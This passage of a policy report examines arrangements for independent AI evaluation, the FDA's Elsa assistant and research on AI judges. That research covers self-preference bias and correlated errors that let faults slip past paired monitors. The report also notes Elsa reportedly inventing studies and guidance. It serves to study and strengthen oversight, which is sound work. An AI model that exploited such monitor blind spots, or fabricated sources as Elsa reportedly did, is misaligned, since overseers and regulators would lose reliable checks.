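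The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations in its standard AEF-1. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the standard bars people from taking part in a company's evaluation if they or their close family hold shares in it. The forum has since set conditions for embedded assessments. According to Charnock and colleagues, these include full editorial control for the evaluators and no significant commercial ties to the developer. Accenture seems unlikely to meet the condition about commercial ties while it sells its services with Claude.

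Kalkar and colleagues propose the most complete separation of functions:

1. Lawmakers decide which AI systems need an evaluation, and standards bodies decide what the evaluation should cover.
2. A designating body approves IVOs and inspects samples of their work. It never carries out evaluations.
3. AI companies pay compulsory fees into a fund.
4. The fund's administrator assigns an IVO to each job, with the help of a committee that compares bids. The company can object only if the IVO has a documented conflict or lacks the right qualifications.
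5. The IVO receives its pay for completing stages of the work, whatever it finds.
6. Regulators and courts decide what to do about the findings.

This resembles the Gujarat package, with two important differences. Gujarat assigned auditors at random, whereas a committee that compares bids can match an evaluator's skills to the job but is also easier to lobby. Gujarat's audits were also easier to check, because an engineer could measure a factory's smoke again. Two competent teams might disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its users, with no way to tell who was right. That makes it much harder to identify bad evaluators and to pay good ones more.

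Kalkar and colleagues propose paying other IVOs to review disputed findings, which would help make up for the designating body's lack of testing experience. Neither the company nor the original evaluator could block the funding. Brundage and colleagues likewise want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, with standards approved by a government body. That board's recent budget cuts suggest that such an auditor would also need protection from the government.

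One separation in Kalkar and colleagues' plan is also weaker than it looks, because the fund's administrator would have separate governance but would still belong to the designating body. If an IVO missed a serious danger, one part of that body would have approved the IVO and another would have picked it for the job, so both would have some reason to defend its work.

Several of the people behind these proposals work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Humane Intelligence. Compulsory evaluations would bring such organisations more work. This conflict of interest is not a reason to dismiss their arguments, but people in this position are unlikely to underestimate how much evaluation is needed.

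### Too few qualified evaluators

All four proposals need people who understand the most advanced models and do not have close ties to the companies that make them. Kalkar and colleagues cite research finding that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and the evaluators they already hire. People in the two groups often know each other socially and think about AI risk in similar ways, so they may overlook the same things.

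Anthropic has six METR evaluators in its offices. If each of the six companies that agreed to the December deadline had a team of that size, they would need 36 evaluators in total. If every evaluator had to leave after a year and stay away from that company for another year, they would need 72, unless evaluators moved between companies. But an evaluator who went straight from Anthropic to OpenAI would take a great deal of confidential knowledge, which Anthropic's redactions in November were meant to protect.

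| Proposal | What would strain the supply of evaluators | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI auditing | Waiting periods between industry and auditing, in both directions | Firms can share work through subcontracts and consortia |
| AEF-1 | Excluding people with shares in the company, or whose family has them | They can still evaluate other companies |
| Embedded assessments | A permanent team at each company, and rotation | Disclosing conflicts instead of excluding everyone with past ties |
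| Designating body and separate fund | Several qualified bidders needed for each job | Training, certification and grants for new organisations |

AEF-1's rule on shares probably excludes the fewest qualified evaluators for the protection it gives. A former OpenAI employee who still owns shares in the company could evaluate Google instead. Waiting periods exclude more people, because many of those who best understand these models have recently worked for a developer. Charnock and colleagues think that excluding everyone with past connections would be impractical and undesirable, and they are probably right for now. A rule against taking a job at a company soon after evaluating it would be easier to defend, because it removes a reason to be lenient without disqualifying anyone from becoming an evaluator.

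The shortage of evaluators is a weaker argument against changing who pays them. A pooled fund could pay the same METR or Faculty staff who would otherwise depend on the company's goodwill or money, without requiring more evaluators. Assignment by a third party would require more, because an administrator with only one qualified candidate has no real choice. The designating body would also hesitate to withdraw an IVO's licence if nobody could replace it. This is a reason to start with the fund and introduce assignment as the number of evaluators grows.

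Training more people would help, but the first Illinois audits are due in 2028, and Kalkar and colleagues point out that there are no criteria or institutions yet for certifying AI evaluators. They also suggest hiring from more fields, such as medicine and education, to evaluate AI used in those settings. These hires would have fewer ties to the developers, but most of them could not judge whether an advanced model was hiding its intentions.

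Evaluators already use AI to make up for a shortage of people. During six days at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

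## AI models used to judge AI models

Like METR and Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute has more material to oversee than people can read. After its July incident, it searched about 40,000 records of past tests. At ten minutes each, one person would need more than three years of full-time work to read them. An AI judge, a model that grades, reviews or monitors another model's output, can do such work much faster and more cheaply.

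Companies also use AI judges in training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) explains that collecting human judgements is slow and expensive, so developers have models label training data and score other models' answers. A new model may therefore learn partly from an older model's judgements. Testing institutes use AI too. The UK institute, for example, had Opus 5 run its simulated scenarios. Regulators have begun to use AI to read the files that companies send them, and the best-documented example comes from medicine.

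### Elsa, the FDA's assistant

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and medical devices, including devices that contain AI. In June 2025 it gave its staff an assistant called Elsa, which runs on a commercial large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Elsa summarises side-effect reports, compares drug labels, and helps staff review clinical trial plans and choose sites to inspect. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, quoted a reviewer as saying that work that had taken two to three days now took six minutes. According to Sidley's *FDA’s Elsa at Eleven Months*, the health secretary testified in April 2026 that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI.

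Elsa's early record was mixed. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that one reviewer uploaded test reports, checked Elsa's answers about them and found only two minor mistakes. Other officials found that Elsa got the names of the FDA's commissioner and chief counsel wrong. The reviewer blamed such errors on the model's knowledge ending in April 2024, but that does not explain why Elsa named a chief counsel who had left in 2021.

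Elsa seems to have made its more serious errors when it had no uploaded document to work from. Three employees told CNN that it had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. In NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, a reviewer describes colleagues searching the FDA's network for official guidance that Elsa had apparently made up.

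In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to HALO, a new platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data sources. This should reduce invented references, because Elsa can now draw on real files. But Athni (2026) warns in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* that a mistake in finding or combining those files could spread through a whole review. Access to more files also does not make a model better at weighing evidence. Turow (2026) writes in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* that, according to an FDA official, an AI tool may report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without assessing the quality of the studies.

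Elsa carries a disclaimer that human experts must make all regulatory decisions, and the FDA says that staff verify all of its inputs and how they use its output. This is hard to reconcile with the time savings, because a reviewer who gets two days' work done in six minutes cannot have checked it thoroughly in that time. One employee told CNN, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." The FDA has also had fewer people to do the checking, because its parent department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and rehired only some of them.

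AI can also influence what the FDA finds out. Since April 2026 the agency has used it to pick low-risk sites for one-day inspections. By May the FDA had completed more than 40 and, according to Sidley, most led to no action. The agency plans to use the results to refine how it chooses sites. But inspectors are likely to find less in one day than in a full inspection, so the AI's ratings may look more accurate than they are. Inspectors can extend a visit if they see something worrying, but fully inspecting a random sample of the sites the AI rated low-risk would be a better check.

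### Buying AI from companies the agency may regulate

Elsa, the FDA's AI tool, first ran on Anthropic's Claude in a part of Amazon's cloud for sensitive government data (Axios, *FDA launches agencywide AI tool*, 2025). In March 2026 the FDA's parent department barred its staff from using Claude because of the president's dispute with Anthropic. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* quotes a notice on an internal FDA website that Google's Gemini would become Elsa's main model. An employee who had helped train reviewers to use Claude said the change would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts."

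The FDA therefore had to change its main model for reasons unrelated to how well it read drug applications. Chew and Yang (2026) warn in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* that a review started with one model and finished with the other might contain inconsistent analysis, which a company could use to challenge the FDA's decision in court.

Google also makes products that need the FDA's permission, such as the heart-rhythm app on its Fitbit devices. If Elsa summarised an application for one of these, Google would have supplied part of the system used to review its own product. There is no sign that Google has abused this position, and FDA staff would still make the decision. But an agency might hesitate to anger a supplier it could not easily replace. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner who also worked for Google's parent company, told NOTUS that partnerships with technology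 firms could create "very adverse conflict of interest issues" if the agency managed them badly. He also thought the FDA would go without the best technology if it avoided such firms.

Elsa may also weaken an older separation, the rule against FDA staff using one company's application to help review another's. Turow points out that the agency's clumsy old systems kept some files apart by accident, and that staff who can search many sources at once might combine them without meaning to. The FDA has tools that limit which data each of its centres can see, and it says that Elsa does not train on anything companies submit.

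In the summer of 2026, it was unclear who was in charge of these safeguards. Makary had left, as had both the FDA's chief AI officer and its acting chief information officer. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported confusion about who governed AI across the agency. The FDA has since appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*.

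### Conflict of interest or bias

When an AI judge favours some models over others, it is safer to call the problem a bias, meaning a systematic error, than a conflict of interest. A conflict of interest normally requires somebody who could gain, and an AI judge has no obvious stake in whether a related model passes a test. It owns no shares and, unlike the mayor in *Tumey v. Ohio*, earns no fee. One of the first detailed studies of the problem, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), calls a text a model's "own" only in the sense that the same model produced it, and does not claim that the model has any notion of itself.

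A company that chooses the AI judge for its own models can have a conflict of interest. It could try several judges and report only the scores from the one that rates its models highest, much as banks shopped among agencies for the best credit ratings before 2008.

A biased verdict misleads people whether or not anyone had a motive, and the law does not always require one. Under *Grolier*, private evidence disqualifies a judge even if the judge has forgotten it. AI judges need different remedies from human ones, because a flat fee or the threat of losing a licence has no effect on software. But a researcher can test a model for bias by having it grade the same text thousands of times and changing only the author's name, which would be impossible with a human judge.

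### Whether models favour their own work

Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those by the other models and by people, without being told who wrote them. All three tended to choose their own. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from the others 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own work better, the models' preference for it rose roughly in proportion.

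GPT-4 also changed its choice 25% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of two summaries. Llama 2 did so 89% of the time, which made its verdicts close to worthless regardless of its bias.

A model that prefers its own work may be right to do so. *Play Favorites* (2025) points out that comparing scores alone can mistake better writing for bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated legitimate from harmful self-preference and found that much of it in capable models was legitimate, because their answers were better. The harmful kind occurred mainly on questions the judge had itself answered wrongly. Stronger models got fewer questions wrong, but when they did, they favoured their own wrong answers more.

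Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, noticed a further problem with the earlier studies. A judge that cannot answer a question correctly may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better, no matter who wrote them. They corrected for this in three steps:

1. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own.
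2. They replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured again.
3. They subtracted the second figure from the first, and counted only the difference as self-preference.

Suppose a judge model votes for its own wrong answer 40% of the time and for another model's wrong answer 36% of the time. Its self-preference is the difference, 4 percentage points, although an earlier study might have counted the whole 40%.

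Roytburg and colleagues re-ran four earlier studies this way. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference those studies had measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. A few of their results show how much the correction varies:

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Self-preference after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
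| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Reading comprehension | 35.3% | 6.5 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Open-ended requests | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Open-ended requests | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended requests | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

A negative figure means the judge was harder on its own bad answers than on another model's. The Qwen results are a reason not to dismiss the problem. After the correction, the three smallest Qwen models showed no self-preference on open-ended requests, but the three larger ones showed 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points, rising with size. This is only one family of models on one task, but today's leading models are far more capable than any of these.

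Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. To remove the effect of writing style, they had each model choose 20 story ingredients, such as characters and events, from the same list of 200, and repeat this 30 times. The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7, with the source of each selection hidden.

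Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar marks. The average self-preference then fell to 0.003 points, effectively zero.

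The experiment is good evidence that self-preference can be an illusion. It does not show that the same judges would be neutral about essays or code, because it removed the writing style a judge would be most likely to recognise.

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges that a selection was either their own or another model's, but half of these labels were false. Selections labeled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher, whether or not the label was true, and all ten judges showed the effect. Panickssery and colleagues had found a similar effect with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but in only one of their two sets of articles.

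### Similar models and shared mistakes

Choosing a different model as the judge avoids self-preference in the strict sense, but a judge can also favor models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models to thousands of difficult questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after an adjustment for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as correct 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the smaller Qwen had scored 41% and Llama 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

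Goel and colleagues compare this to interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. Much of it may have a simpler explanation that doesn't require favouritism. A judge without an answer key has to work out the answer itself, and if it makes the same mistake as the model it is marking, it will mark the wrong answer as right.

Such shared mistakes are common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But agreement was also higher between more accurate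 models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models when comparing only models from different developers.

The models in both studies are now old. If the trend has continued, the best available judge for a leading model is also among the most likely to share its blind spots.

### How much a second checker adds

Suppose two AI judges check the same records and each misses 10% of the faults. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that one judge missing a fault doesn't make the other more likely to miss it, both judges will miss the same 1% of the faults (0.1 × 0.1).

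If their mistakes are correlated, both will miss more. For two judges with the same miss rate *p* and an error correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

A correlation of 0 means the mistakes are independent, and a correlation of 1 means the judges always miss the same faults. If each judge misses 10% of faults and the correlation is 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of faults.

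| Error correlation | Share of faults both miss | Faults missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second judge misses more than half of the faults that the first one missed. An overseer who assumed the errors were independent would expect 10 faults to get past both judges, when 55 would.

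A second checker's independence can therefore matter more than its skill. A checker that missed half of all faults, but did so independently of the first checker, would leave 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of faults undetected, slightly less than the 5.5% left by the skilled but correlated judge.

The correlation is hard to determine for AI judges that look for dangerous behaviour. The 60% that Kim and colleagues measured cannot go into the formula because it is the share of matching wrong answers on a multiple-choice test, not a correlation. An overseer could estimate the correlation by planting known faults in test records and comparing which faults each judge missed.

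The same reasoning applies when one model does several jobs. The FDA uses AI in reviewing applications, choosing inspection sites and preparing some warning letters. If the same model misread a company's data at each stage, the repeated error would look like independent confirmation. Congress did not have software in mind when it wrote the separation rule in the Administrative Procedure Act.

### Separating the judge from the model it judges

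Choosing a judge from another vendor removes the most obvious commercial conflict but does much less to prevent shared mistakes. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. Sharing an architecture, the basic design of the network, added about 8 points. These differences are small compared with the average agreement of 42% or 60%.

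Rival developers train their models on much of the same public text and use similar methods, so their models may make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any connection between the models. Goel and colleagues doubt that a new architecture alone would make models diverse enough. A buyer who wants an independent judge should therefore measure how much the judge's errors overlap with those of the model it will examine.

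A panel of judges from several vendors has the same limitation. Researchers have used such panels to measure bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), for example, used one model each from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek to decide what counted as a good answer. If all three made the same mistake, the study would have counted a correct judgment against the judge that made it. Studies that use mathematics problems or working code avoid this problem because they can check the answers directly.

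Overseers have little reason not to hide who produced the work. Doing so takes little effort, and Chae and colleagues could change a score just by changing the label. It does take more than removing a name, however. GPT-4 could often recognise its own summaries without a label, and the record of a long task may mention the developer's tools or the model's name. Rewriting the text in a neutral style could hide more, but might also remove evidence the judge needs. Blinding also doesn't correct mistakes that the judge shares with the model it is judging.

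Some developers might prefer to have the judge reason at length before giving a verdict. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that this reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of a benefit after correcting for uncertainty.

Having people re-check a random sample of the judge's work is the best of these options because it can reveal any kind of error, including errors that all the models share. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each AI judge against known correct answers for each model it evaluates, since a judge can be accurate about one model and too generous to another. In accounting and pollution control, re-inspection also has better evidence behind it than most remedies. People make mistakes too, but their mistakes probably resemble a model's less than another model's would. Kim and colleagues cite research showing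 that different models' responses to creative tasks are much more alike than different people's are.

People who check an AI judge's verdicts have to be able to disagree with it. They need enough time to read a record, and they should form their own view of it before they see the AI's verdict. They also need to keep their skills. Athni worries that FDA reviewers who rely on Elsa to analyse evidence will gradually become worse at spotting Elsa's errors.

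A sample of reasonable size works well for finding common faults but badly for finding rare ones. If people read 300 randomly chosen records that the AI judge had passed and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the passed records were faulty. But if one passed record in 10,000 contained a serious fault, a sample of 300 would have only about a 3% chance of including one. Planting faults among the records would also test the judge on rare but serious faults, but only on kinds somebody had already thought of.
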